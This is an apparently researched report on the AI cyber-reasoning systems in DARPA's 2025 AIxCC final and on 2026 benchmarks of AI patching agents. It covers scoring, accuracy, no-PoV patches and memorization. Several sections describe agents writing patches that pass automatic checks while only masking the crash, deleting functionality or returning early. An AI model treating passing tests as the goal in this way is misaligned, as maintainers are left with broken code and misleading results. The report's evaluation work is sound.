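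The other four teams submitted only patches based on a PoV. Trail of Bits reported that Team Atlanta had built a feature for patching without a PoV but switched it off before the final to avoid accuracy penalties. Kim and colleagues give precision as the reason for requiring a PoV. Under the scoring formula, this requirement probably lowered the teams' scores. It makes more sense outside the contest, where a maintainer would otherwise have to read three patches for a flaw that might not exist.

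FuzzingBrain could accept a patch on little evidence. In a full scan, a model scored each function that the harness could reach from 1 to 10 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. FuzzingBrain discarded functions that scored below 7, kept up to five of the rest and told a model that the vulnerability lay in one or more of them. It then ran a fuzzer on the patched program for 60 seconds, according to Sheng and colleagues, or 25 seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues, who read the submitted code. The patch passed if the fuzzer caused no new crash.

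That test could hardly distinguish a good patch from a useless one. FuzzingBrain reached this stage only after hours of searching without producing a crash, so another minute of fuzzing would probably find nothing even if the patch had changed nothing important. Zhang and colleagues report that a model also judged whether each no-PoV patch was superficial, which added a second check but no evidence from running the code.

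Nobody has published a success rate for no-PoV patches alone. In the bundles, 79 of 85 pairings of a PoV with a patch were correct, compared with one of three pairings of a patch with a bug report and no PoV, but three cases are too few for a firm conclusion. Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team had low patch accuracy overall, but speculative patches may not have been the main cause. Sheng and colleagues discovered after the final that a missing parameter had silently crashed FuzzingBrain's checking programs, so the system had sent many patches without testing them against the PoVs it already had.

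Three systems repaired some of the five overflows in shadowsocks without having a PoV for them, although they were not trying to write no-PoV patches and two of them normally required a PoV. Their models had corrected a repeated mistake throughout the function. A model can thus usefully extend a repair beyond the crash that prompted it, especially when there is a proven flaw nearby to use as an example.

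### Judging whether a reported flaw was real

The 13 bug reports, eight of which described real bugs, tested a model's judgment more directly. Atlantis and Buttercup confirmed a report only if it matched a PoV they had found. They never marked a report false, since failing to find a crash doesn't prove there is no flaw. Shellphish's Artiphishell and Lacrosse's system submitted a model's opinion, whether it judged the report real or false. BugBuster did the same, but looked for a matching PoV if the model was unsure. RoboDuck compared each report with its list of suspected bugs, initially marked unmatched reports false, and changed its answer if new evidence appeared.

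FuzzingBrain combined the two approaches. It accepted a matching PoV as confirmation of a report and otherwise had three models vote. Sheng and colleagues write that the vote could confirm or reject a report, but Zhang and colleagues found that the submitted code used it only to confirm them.

| Team | Basis for a verdict | Verdicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Model's opinion, or a PoV if the model was unsure | 13 | 10 |
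| Shellphish | Model's opinion | 12 | 9 |
| Fuzzing Brain | PoV, or a majority of three models | 7 | 7 |
| Team Atlanta | PoV | 8 | 6 |
| Theori | List of suspected bugs | 7 | 5 |
| Trail of Bits | PoV | 1 | 1 |
| Lacrosse | Model's opinion | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues give Theori's accuracy as 62.5%. This fits five correct answers among eight submissions, one of which RoboDuck later replaced.

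The systems that relied on a model to judge whether reports were real earned the most points, but they were only slightly more accurate than a program that called every report real. That program would have classified eight of the 13 reports correctly, compared with 10 for BugBuster and nine for Artiphishell. With so few reports, their lead over it could easily be luck.

FuzzingBrain did better than its score suggests. It confirmed seven of the eight real reports and none of the five false ones. If unconfirmed reports were counted as rejected, FuzzingBrain would have classified 12 of the 13 correctly, compared with nine for Atlantis and six for Buttercup, although Buttercup had stopped running before the contest ended. Zhang and colleagues attribute FuzzingBrain's accuracy to PoV evidence, but they don't say how many of its seven confirmations came from a PoV and how many from the models'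 vote.

A PoV proves that some flaw exists, but deciding whether it is the reported flaw takes judgment. In Atlantis, a model made that decision by comparing the report with the crash log and any patch. In the team's own tests with both kinds of evidence, the model declared 57 matches, of which four were wrong. Atlantis confirmed two false reports in the final, both because of wrong matches.

### How autonomous the systems were

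Because DARPA barred human help during the round, all seven systems were autonomous in the sense that nobody chose an input, approved a patch or restarted a program. But the organizers had supplied the goal, the harnesses, the deadlines and the scoring rules, and each team had chosen its system's tools, tests, prompts and submission limits.

Some of these choices, made before the round began, determined results. To save money, the Fuzzing Brain team switched off the sanitizer that detects signed integer overflows, so FuzzingBrain could not prove the flaw planted in the video decoder dav1d. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw. Building Wireshark took most of that time, and Atlantis failed to repair one Wireshark flaw that its MultiRetrieval agent later repaired in a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues. Both limits were reasonable ways to save resources, but the systems could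 not change them when they turned out badly.

Prompts could also contain a mistaken assumption. FuzzingBrain's basic prompt stated that the code change "introduces a vulnerability", but some of the changes in the final contained no planted flaw. The fixed crash test kept this assumption from producing false PoVs, but FuzzingBrain also made it when patching without a PoV, where there was no such test.

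The teams also used the three practice rounds to correct their systems. The Fuzzing Brain team, for example, ran out of credit with one model provider during practice. It found that much of the money had gone on running models on harnesses that could never reach the flaw, so before the final the team set a time limit on each search.

Within these limits, models chose which code to read, proposed causes and wrote new code, and nobody could have listed these decisions in advance. Trail of Bits reported that Buttercup submitted the largest patch of the contest, at more than 300 lines. The 2025 systems were more autonomous in designing a repair than Mechanical Phish, which chose its defenses from a fixed list in 2016, but they had little freedom to change their overall strategy.

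The models' judgment was most useful where a reliable test could check it. When a model guessed an input that crashed the program, anyone could reproduce the crash, and a wrong guess wasted some money and a moment of computing time. The models' success in delta scans does not seem to have depended on directed fuzzing, a conventional method that steers a fuzzer toward chosen code. Atlantis and BugBuster used it, but Zhang and colleagues do not credit it with any delta-scan discovery that the other systems missed. Patches were harder to judge because the available tests checked only part of what mattered, and bug reports without a PoV often could not be tested at all.

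Gaps in the logs make it much less certain how much of the final result to credit to the models. The organizers designed their logging for live monitoring and scoring, not later analysis. Sheng and colleagues found that FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day, but they could not find out why, because most of its logs were on temporary machines that the cloud service had since recycled. Kim and colleagues could not identify which agent wrote five of Atlantis's acceptable patches. Because their logs were truncated, they also reported that Atlantis correctly assessed eight of 10 valid bug reports. The contest had only eight valid reports, and its official database records six correct verdicts for Atlantis.

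The systems' code shows which techniques each one had available, but measuring what each technique contributed would require rerunning the systems with individual parts removed. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt this, because the systems are large, differ greatly from one another and rely heavily on expensive models.

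## How often patches in the 2025 final were wrong

DARPA classified about half the patches in the 2025 final as inaccurate. That figure is a poor estimate of how many were wrong, because the rules counted some working patches as inaccurate and left out patches that failed functional tests. The best evidence on subtle errors comes from a laboratory test of two patching agents, in which reviewers read the patches.

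### How DARPA judged a patch

According to the AIxCC (2025) scoring guide, DARPA's server applied each patch to the original code, built the program and ran all the functional tests it had. It tested each patch separately from the system's other patches. After the challenge's deadline, each patch also had to stop every known PoV for its flaw, including those from rival teams and the organizers.

The test was stricter for flaws with more PoVs. In the guide's worked example, one flaw has five PoVs, from three teams and a challenge author, while another has only one, from the team that found it. If that team also patches the flaw, its patch only has to stop an input its own system already had. This situation was probably most common with zero-days, for which the organizers usually had no PoV of their own. Trail of Bits pointed out that the rule also let teams hurt their rivals, since a PoV that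 got past a rival's patch would lower the rival's accuracy.

DARPA classed each patch as accurate, inaccurate or neutral:

| Result | Classification |
|---|---|
| The patch did not apply, or the program did not build | Inaccurate |
| The patch did not fully stop any known flaw | Inaccurate |
| The patch edited the harness or the tests | Inaccurate |
| The program built but failed a functional test | Neutral |
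| The patch passed, but the system's other patches covered the same flaws | Inaccurate |
| The patch passed and DARPA selected it for scoring | Accurate |

It is unclear how DARPA classed a patch that failed both the functional tests and the PoVs. The functional tests come first in AIxCC's guide, which suggests that such a patch counted as neutral. Zhang and colleagues put the PoVs first, which would make the patch inaccurate.

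A patch that failed a functional test earned no points but did not lower the team's accuracy. According to the guide, this was because developers routinely submit a change, see which automatic tests fail and try again, and because a CRS might have no way of running the tests itself. A system could therefore use DARPA's server for some of its testing, checking a patch's result there and then sending a corrected patch. This rule was much more lenient than the 2016 availability score.

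DARPA treated redundant patches more harshly. It looked for the smallest set of a system's patches that repaired every flaw the system had fixed, and it counted the system's other working patches as inaccurate. It also preferred specific patches to broad ones. Suppose a system submits three working patches, one for flaw A, one for flaw B and one that repairs both. The guide puts specificity first, so DARPA would select the two narrow patches and the system's accuracy would be 67%. If set size came first, as Zhang and colleagues describe, DARPA would select only the combined patch and the accuracy would be 33%.

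Even when a system replaced a working patch with a better one for the same flaw, DARPA normally scored the later patch and counted the earlier one as inaccurate.

### Why the accuracy rate misses broken functions

Patch accuracy in the contest was

accurate patches ÷ (accurate patches + inaccurate patches),

with neutral patches left out altogether. Suppose a system submits ten patches, of which five are accurate, one fails to stop its flaw and four break a function that the tests cover. Its accuracy is 5 ÷ 6 = 83%, although only half its patches are usable. Another system submits five accurate patches and five redundant ones. Its accuracy is 50%, although all ten work.

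Some patches also break a function that no test covers, and these can count as accurate. The accuracy rate therefore does not reflect the damage patches did to other functions, whether or not the functional tests found it.

A separate count of functional-test failures would fill part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues had access to the contest's database, but even the latest revision of their study doesn't include one. The main page of AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* doesn't either, but it links to the software that calculated the scores from the contest's event logs. Someone with those logs could probably work out the number.

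Human review may have caught some of the errors that the tests missed. According to the guide, patches would be reviewed further after the round "to assess quality and integrity". *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the patching module of Team Atlanta's system, reports that the organizers validated submitted patches by hand, so a patch had to be semantically correct to score. However, the guide sets no standard for that review, and Zhang and colleagues describe the classification entirely in terms of tests. It is therefore unclear how many patches the reviewers rejected, or whether they rejected any for subtle changes in behavior.

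The organizers knew that a patch could pass the tests and still be unacceptable to a maintainer. AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, their notes on the systemd challenge, describes a flaw in code that reads rules for handling devices. The code kept two records of where a rule's text began. These could disagree, and in one case this let an attacker write outside the allotted memory. The organizers predicted that an AI agent would add a bounds check or a more complicated memory allocation. Either could stop the bad write, but they thought a maintainer would accept only a patch that removed the faulty record and used the other one throughout. Three teams scored with patches on this challenge, which had four flaws, but the notes do not show which flaws the teams repaired or how.

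### The counts by team

Zhang and colleagues report how many patches counted toward each team's accuracy and what share of them were accurate. The numbers of accurate and inaccurate patches below are calculated from those figures. The table combines the two teams with the fewest patches.

| Team | Counted patches | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 43 | 31.7% |
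| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 46 | 23.3% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 6 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 5 | 79.2% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse | 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| All seven | 202 | 99 | 103 | 49% |

The 99 accurate patches repaired far fewer than 99 flaws because several systems often repaired the same one. DARPA credited the finalists with patching 43 planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues count 12 patched zero-days.

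The pooled accuracy rate of 49% mostly reflects two teams. Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team submitted 123 of the 202 counted patches (61%) and 89 of the 103 inaccurate ones (86%). Of the other teams' 79 patches, 65 (82%) were accurate.

Most of those two teams' inaccurate patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect causes such as writing patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. For example, five overflows were planted in one function of shadowsocks. Suppose a system treats them as separate flaws and writes five patches, each of which corrects the whole function. All five patches work, but DARPA selects only one, so the system's accuracy on the challenge is 20%.

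Some patches in the bursts were probably bad, since FuzzingBrain sent many without testing them properly. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of the 89 inaccurate patches were redundant and how many failed to stop a flaw, so the true failure rate for these two teams could be much lower than the rate in the table.

Theori looks better when judged by its bundles, in which systems declared which patch went with which PoV. A system could revise its bundles until the deadline, and DARPA scored at most one per flaw, so they reflect the system's final choices. Theori's patches stopped the paired PoV in 16 of 18 cases, compared with eight of 11 for the Fuzzing Brain team and 89 of 95, or 94%, for all seven teams. Of the eight incorrect bundles of all kinds, seven failed because the patch did not work and one because the system had linked the wrong items.

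The test for bundled patches was easier because each had to stop only the PoV it was paired with. Even so, a maintainer who received only Theori's bundled patches would have seen far fewer failures than the team's 31.7% accuracy implies.

Team Atlanta's total also depends on which patches are counted. The team's account of Atlantis lists acceptable patches for 42 flaws, the contest data show 34 correct pairings of a patch with a PoV, and only 31 patches counted as accurate. The 42 probably include patches that later failed on rivals' PoVs or proved redundant. Because DARPA scored at most one bundle per patch, the 34 pairings should involve 34 different patches, so at least three stopped the crash they were paired with but did not count as accurate.

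The PatchIsland paper by Kim and colleagues reports the same 31 repairs as a success rate of 72.1% rather than 83.8%, because it divides by 43 vulnerabilities instead of the 37 counted patches. The 43 are probably the flaws for which Atlantis had a PoV, since 43 PoVs averaging 1.85 points each would match its PoV score. If so, Atlantis repaired 72.1% of the flaws it had proved.

### Patches that passed every test and were still wrong

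Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching agents in a laboratory on the 63 planted flaws: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and Team Atlanta's MultiRetrieval. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. For each flaw, both agents received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report, and each ran three times.

The researchers first ran the usual build, PoV and functional tests on the patches. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that had passed.

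| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a correct patch after review | Flaws whose passing patches were all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 | 26 of 57 (46%) |

Judged by the automatic checks alone, the agents repaired 84% and 90% of the flaws, but after review the shares fell to 52% and 49%.

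Zhang and colleagues present the 38% and 46% as shares of patches, but the arithmetic shows that they are shares of flaws. They counted a flaw as repaired if any of the three runs produced a correct patch, even if another run produced a wrong one that also passed. An organization that ran such an agent once and installed the first patch to pass would probably get a wrong patch more often than these percentages suggest.

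Reviewing the patches took two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 45 minutes for each combination of agent and flaw that had a passing patch. The models cost $341 in total, so checking the patches cost far more than writing them.

These error rates do not apply directly to the finalists. Claude Code did not enter the contest, and MultiRetrieval took part only as one of the eight agents in Atlantis. The laboratory agents had an easier task in some ways, because they did not have to find the flaws or divide time and money among dozens of challenges. But their patches faced weaker tests than those in the contest, where a patch also had to stop the PoVs that rival teams had found. That requirement would probably have exposed some incomplete repairs.

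Zhang and colleagues nevertheless compare the two directly, treating the contest's inaccurate patches as semantically incorrect. They conclude that most finalists made such errors less often than the laboratory agents. The scoring rules do not support this comparison. The contest counted some redundant patches as inaccurate even though they worked, and it may have counted as accurate some patches that a careful reader would have rejected. A fair comparison would require the same reviewers to judge both sets of patches by the same standard.

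There is better evidence that the finalists could sometimes do more than the laboratory agents. They patched 16 flaws that neither agent repaired correctly, including several for which an agent's patch was incomplete or changed the program's behavior. But the agents correctly repaired nine flaws that no finalist patched. Because most finalists had comparable patching agents, Zhang and colleagues attribute the finalists' failure to patch those nine mainly to missing PoVs, overloaded schedules and breakdowns.

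### What the wrong patches did

Many of the wrong patches prevented the crash without fixing its cause. For example, when a flaw made a program loop forever, the agents often capped the number of repetitions. The faulty loop remained, and such a cap can also stop the program from finishing a legitimate file that needs more repetitions.

Other patches were incomplete. In Mongoose, a networking library, the agents repaired the files named in the crash report but missed a combined file containing the same code. Some errors came from not knowing enough about the software's domain. In Wireshark patches, agents confused the length a network packet declares for itself with a length the program had already verified. An attacker can put any number in the packet, so the program can't safely rely on the declared length.

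Four further examples show how a patch can remove a crash and do new damage.

One patch stopped the image library libavif from reading past the end of a block of memory but gave pixels at the edge of the image the wrong colors. Image files often store brightness for every pixel but color for only some. To display such an image, a program can calculate a pixel's color partly from neighboring samples, and at the edge one of those samples is missing.

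As a simplified example, suppose a color value is three-quarters of the nearest sample plus one-quarter of the next, and the last sample in a row is 200. Repeating that sample in place of the missing neighbor gives the correct edge value, 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 200 = 200. A patch that avoids the bad read by using zero instead gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 0 = 150. The image still opens, so a test would catch the error only if it compared edge pixels with their expected values.

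Commons-compress is a Java library that packs and unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. The planted flaw let a malicious archive use such a link to reach files outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. A correct patch checks where each link leads, rejects dangerous links, and leaves safe ones unchanged. One agent's patch instead replaced relative links with absolute ones, which give the full path.

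Suppose a user unpacks an archive into `/home/ana/project`, and the archive contains a link called `current` that points to `releases/v2`. The patched library changes the target to `/home/ana/project/releases/v2`. The link works at first, so the patch passes a test that opens the link right after unpacking. If the user then moves the project to `/srv/project`, the link still points to the old location, so it either stops working or, if the user kept a copy there, opens the wrong version of the files.

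**Unreachable code in shadowsocks.** In the function with the five overflows, one patch added an extra `break`, a C instruction that leaves the current loop or block immediately. Part of the code for encoding data could then never run. A simplified version of the mistake looks like this:

```
if (no_space_left) break;
break;
encode_character();
```

The first line is a sensible check, but the second always exits the block, so the program never reaches the third. The code still compiles. Rerunning a PoV does not reveal the mistake, because the skipped code never runs and so cannot cause a crash. Functional tests reveal it only if one of them depends on the skipped code. If that code handled accented letters, a test using only unaccented text would still pass.

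A flaw planted in systemd was a double free. According to AIxCC's notes, systemd's functions for releasing memory are supposed to clear the variable that held the block's address. The flaw omitted this step, so an automatic cleanup later found the old address and released the block again. The right repair was to restore the step in the shared function.

One agent instead deleted a call that released memory. The block was no longer released twice, but in some circumstances it was never released. DARPA had ruled out a broader version of this repair, deleting every call to `free`. A short test may not reveal such a leak, but it can gradually use up the memory of a program that runs for months.

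Another patch for the same flaw cleared the variable where the crash occurred. That stopped the crash, but any other code that used the faulty function could still release memory twice. The organizers had found at least two harnesses that triggered the flaw, so running more PoVs could expose the incomplete repair. More PoVs would not have exposed the altered colors or the rewritten links, which don't make the program crash.

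### Which checks went with higher accuracy

Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model analyze failed attempts. The table compares the five teams with more than 10 counted patches on some of these checks and two other design choices.

| Team | PoVs run before submission | Fuzzing of the patched program | Filter for redundant patches | No-PoV patches | Accuracy |
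|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | Up to 20 per flaw | 5 minutes | Yes | No | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | All | None | Yes | No | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None | Yes | No | 79.2% |
| Theori | All | None | No | Yes | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | Up to 5 | Under a minute or so, no-PoV patches only | No | Yes | 23.3% |

The clearest difference between the accurate systems and the others is the filter for redundant patches. The three accurate systems each calculated a small set of patches that covered all their known PoVs, while Theori's system and FuzzingBrain did not. Because DARPA counted redundant patches as inaccurate, such a filter would raise a team's accuracy even if it did not improve any patch. Testing against several PoVs does not separate the two groups, since Theori's system ran every PoV it had, as Team Atlanta's did, and FuzzingBrain was designed to run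 up to five.

The same three systems also submitted no patches without a PoV, so the results cannot separate the filter's effect from the effect of avoiding speculative patches. Software faults complicate the comparison further, because a system with well-designed checks could still do badly if those checks failed to run, as FuzzingBrain's did.

Atlantis also had a safeguard that the table omits. During development, Kim and colleagues noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned from it early, and that these patches passed when a project had few functional tests. Because Atlantis submitted the first acceptable patch, these agents could have supplied most of its patches. The team therefore first ran the agents it judged more likely to write correct patches, which may have improved accuracy as much as any test did.

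Shellphish's perfect record is encouraging, but it covers only 11 patches. If each had independently had Team Atlanta's 83.8% chance of being accurate, all 11 would still have been accurate about one time in seven. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record to strict filtering, including the five minutes of fuzzing, and to the particular challenges Shellphish's system patched. Strict filtering can discard good patches. Shellphish earned only about a third as many patch points as Team Atlanta, although its system's configuration problem accounts for part of the gap.

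A better test would run one system on the same flaws with and without each check, then have reviewers read the patches. Fuzzing a patched program may show that it can still crash, but it would not normally reveal a wrong color or a rewritten link. o2lab, the research group behind FuzzingBrain, similarly listed patch validation among the problems to work on next in slides for a DEF CON talk, because the existing checks were only PoVs and functional tests.

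## Stricter tests of AI-written patches in 2026

In the laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code, using a model from February 2025, correctly repaired 33 of the 63 planted flaws. In 2026, researchers repeated that test with newer models and built other tests with harder bugs and better checks. The newer models wrote more correct patches, but a large share of the patches that stopped a crash were still wrong.

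### The contest's flaws with newer models

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports tests of 10 combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026, on the same 63 flaws. As in the earlier test, each agent started from a working PoV, and its patch had to pass the usual automatic checks. If the patch failed, the agent saw the error messages and could try twice more. Team members then reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

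The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71%), and about 80% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were correct. The weakest repaired about 36 flaws (57%), and about 60% of its passing patches were correct. In the 2025 test, Claude Code correctly repaired 52% of flaws, and 62% of its passing patches were correct. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the 2025 test gave an agent credit if any of three runs succeeded, while Team Atlanta ran each combination once.

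The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed every automatic check. The most common fault, in 55 of them, was a change to the program's normal behavior. For example, several agents added a necessary check for a missing value but also made the function return early, which skipped later processing. Another 38 patches treated the symptom but not the cause. Many agents also repeated the Wireshark packet-length mistake from the 2025 test.

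Team Atlanta then had a model choose among patches written by different agents for the same flaw. The model was told only that the patches had passed the automatic checks. Choosing among three candidates worked about as well as the best single agent, or better, and adding more candidates did not reliably help. Comparing patches can therefore catch some errors that tests miss, though it can't help when every candidate is wrong. Atlantis did not compare patches in the contest.

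Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, tested whether specialized patching systems were still worth building. On 19 Java flaws from the contest's delta scans, they ran rebuilt versions of three designs the finalists had used: a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent and a group of cooperating agents. The best of these repaired 13 flaws, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 16 but used many more tokens.

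A difference of three flaws is small. Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests. Claude Code met that standard on 84% of the flaws, the same share as on the automatic checks in the 2025 test. Reviewers in the 2025 test then found that many of the patches were wrong.

### A patch that stops the crash and leaves the error

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of Maryland, uses a bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, to illustrate the problem. Mruby's compiler turns a Ruby program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. The two must agree on how to pass arguments, the values a program hands to a function. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments individually but packs 15 or more into an array, which the virtual machine expects to find.

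The bug affected certain assignments that included a named argument. The named argument and the assigned value take up two places, so the compiler should have started packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but it started at 14. With 13 ordinary arguments, it left all 15 values unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated the first value as the address of an array and read memory outside the permitted area.

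mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first value was really an array. The PoV no longer crashed mruby, but the compiler still produced the wrong instructions. The agent had also protected only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment elsewhere still caused the illegal read.

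The patch also allowed an error that users might not notice because it doesn't cause a crash. If the first argument is an array, it passes the new check, and mruby unpacks it as if it were the complete list of arguments. For example, if that array contains the numbers 3 and 4, the function receives only those two numbers, without the other 14 values, and returns an answer based on the wrong data.

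The agent had edited the place the crash report pointed to, which was common. The mruby bug comes from SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks. On those tasks, OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a function on the crash stack (the list of functions active when the program crashed) in 81% of its patches. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, but Codex still edited a function on the stack in 64% of them.

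### Memorized patches

Codex stopped the PoV on 97.3% of SEC-bench's tasks. Shen and colleagues suspected that memory explained part of this success, because the bugs were public and the models might have seen the developers' repairs during training. To measure the resemblance between an agent's patch and the developers' patch, they devised a score called DiffBLEU:

0.3 × text match + 0.3 × keyword-weighted text match + 0.2 × structure match + 0.2 × data-flow match

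The text terms compare the added and removed lines, ignoring comments and the wording of messages. The other two terms compare the surrounding code, including how values move through it. A patch scoring above 0.75 counted as memorized. Three researchers judged the similarity of sample patches by hand. On a separate sample, the 0.75 threshold gave no false alarms and seldom missed a similar pair.

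By this measure, 22.0% of Codex's patches were memorized. The figure was 27.7% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and 24.3% for OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average was 25%, compared with 11% when the same models were given only the faulty code and no tools.

However, DiffBLEU measures resemblance, which can have causes other than copying. A missing bounds check often has one natural repair, so a programmer who had never seen the original patch might write almost the same lines. Shen and colleagues suggest that the wider context helped agents recall old patches, but it may also have helped them work out the right repair. The companies don't publish their training data, so nobody outside them can tell which explanation is correct. The 25% figure is a reason to distrust scores on old public bugs, but it doesn't measure how often agents copied patches.

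Agents can also look up and copy a repair that they don't remember. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a Claude Code agent with web access that was repairing a compression package. It had fetched the developers' patch by its fourth action after reading the bug report. Another agent searched a project's history, found an earlier commit with the same change and followed it almost line by line. A human developer would reasonably do that too, but it reveals little about how an agent would handle a new bug.

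### How PatchBench tests a patch

PatchBench contains 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues kept only bugs whose repair lay outside the crash stack. They also compared two lists of functions, those active when the program first reached the place needing repair and those active at the crash, and required that

functions on both lists ÷ functions on either list ≤ 1/2.

If each list has four functions and they share two, there are six different functions and the ratio is 2/6, so the bug qualifies.

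To make memorized patches useless, the researchers moved each bug into newer code. They reversed the developers' repair to get a change that introduced the bug, and searched for the latest version of the project where that change still worked. They then rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops. In the resulting tasks, DiffBLEU classed at most 1.4% of patches from the three agents as memorized. Part of this drop probably comes from the choice of bugs, since about 40% of the patches edited entirely different places from the correct repair.

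The researchers also wrote a reference patch for each task by hand, because the recorded human repairs were sometimes wrong. One commit listed as the repair of an overflow in the graphics library Skia only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the PoV stopped working but the overflow remained.

To check an agent's patch, the researchers ran two fuzzers for 10 minutes each. Generated inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the reference version served as extra PoVs. One fuzzer stayed close to the path of the original PoV and produced a median of 33 new PoVs per bug, compared with four from the ordinary fuzzer. A patch passed the security check only if it stopped all the extra PoVs.

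The semantic check used inputs that crashed neither version. On these inputs, the patched program had to avoid new sanitizer errors and produce the same output as the reference version, such as the same decoded values or files. It also had to pass every unit test (a functional test of one small part of the program) that the reference version passed. An agent solved a task only if its patch passed both the security check and the semantic check.

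### The 2025 systems against general agents

The researchers reran the three top AIxCC systems with 2026 models. Buttercup and RoboDuck used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Atlantis used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares them with the three best general agents. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of patches that stopped the original PoV but failed the full checks.

| System | Stopped original PoV | Stopped all PoVs | Passed semantic check | Solved | Wrong among patches that stopped original PoV |
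|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% | 41% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 36% |

For autonomous remediation, the last column matters more than the number of tasks solved, because a missing patch is safer than a wrong one. RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but its crash-stopping patches were wrong slightly less often than Codex's. This may be because RoboDuck let the model end a run when it was not confident enough, though RoboDuck may also have finished only the easier tasks. If an organization had installed every patch that stopped the original PoV, more than a third of those patches would have been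 wrong with any of the six systems.

The semantic pass rates are the most direct evidence on whether patches broke working functionality, but a patch also failed if it left in place a wrong output that the bug had caused, as in mruby. The rates also cover patches that did not stop the crash, which is why RoboDuck's semantic rate can exceed its PoV rate.

Unit tests better measure damage to existing functions. Codex failed them on 10.3% of tasks, Buttercup on 18.8% and Atlantis on 19.2%. RoboDuck failed them on 31.5%, which probably includes runs that ended without a usable patch. The agents' instructions included commands for rebuilding the program and rerunning the PoV, but none for running the unit tests. In ordinary use, a system could run those tests before submitting and discard many of the patches that fail them.

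Patches that failed only the comparison of outputs would be much harder to catch. Codex produced 18 of them, and Shen and colleagues confirmed by hand that all were wrong. Fifteen changed the wrong part of the program, and three rejected valid input.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the errors that would remain after very thorough automatic testing. Without the output comparison, Codex would have passed on 67.7% of tasks instead of 59.2%. The reviewers also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause. The share of wrong patches among those that passed everything except the output comparison is therefore

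1 − (59.2 × 0.929) ÷ 67.7 = 19%.

The same calculation gives 23% for Atlantis. An organization repairing a new bug could not compare outputs this way, because it would have no reference patch. It could compare the patched program with the unpatched one, but a good patch is sometimes meant to change the output.

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoV but failed the full checks, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays. Some patches were cruder, such as Buttercup's patch for the network-analysis library nDPI, which stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

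The AIxCC systems did worse partly because their designers had built them around weaker models. One of Atlantis's agents could edit only one function per patch. In Buttercup, the component that looks up relevant code failed on 23.5% of tasks, leaving the system with no patch to submit for them. By contrast, Codex and OpenHands finished within one percentage point of each other when they used the same model.

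This helps reconcile two claims from March. Team Atlanta concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, while Xu and colleagues emphasized the system's design. Team Atlanta had compared only general agents, which work in similar ways. A rigid design can limit a good model's performance, but among flexible agents most of the difference in results comes from the model.

### How far the rates apply to ordinary bugs

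PatchBench's designers chose bugs whose cause lies away from the crash, so its rates are not estimates for ordinary bugs. Only 31% of SEC-bench's tasks were of this kind. In the last-name program, the faulty line is also the one that overflows the memory, so an agent that follows the crash report finds it immediately. Agents would probably do better on bugs like that, but PatchBench didn't include them.

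Atlantis also had a larger budget than most agents, with $20 per task ($5 for each of four machines) rather than $5. It still ran out of money on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 6.6% for Codex. Raising the limit to $25 increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, but the researchers did not repeat this experiment with the AIxCC systems. If Atlantis had solved every task on which it ran out of money, its score would have been at most about 60%.

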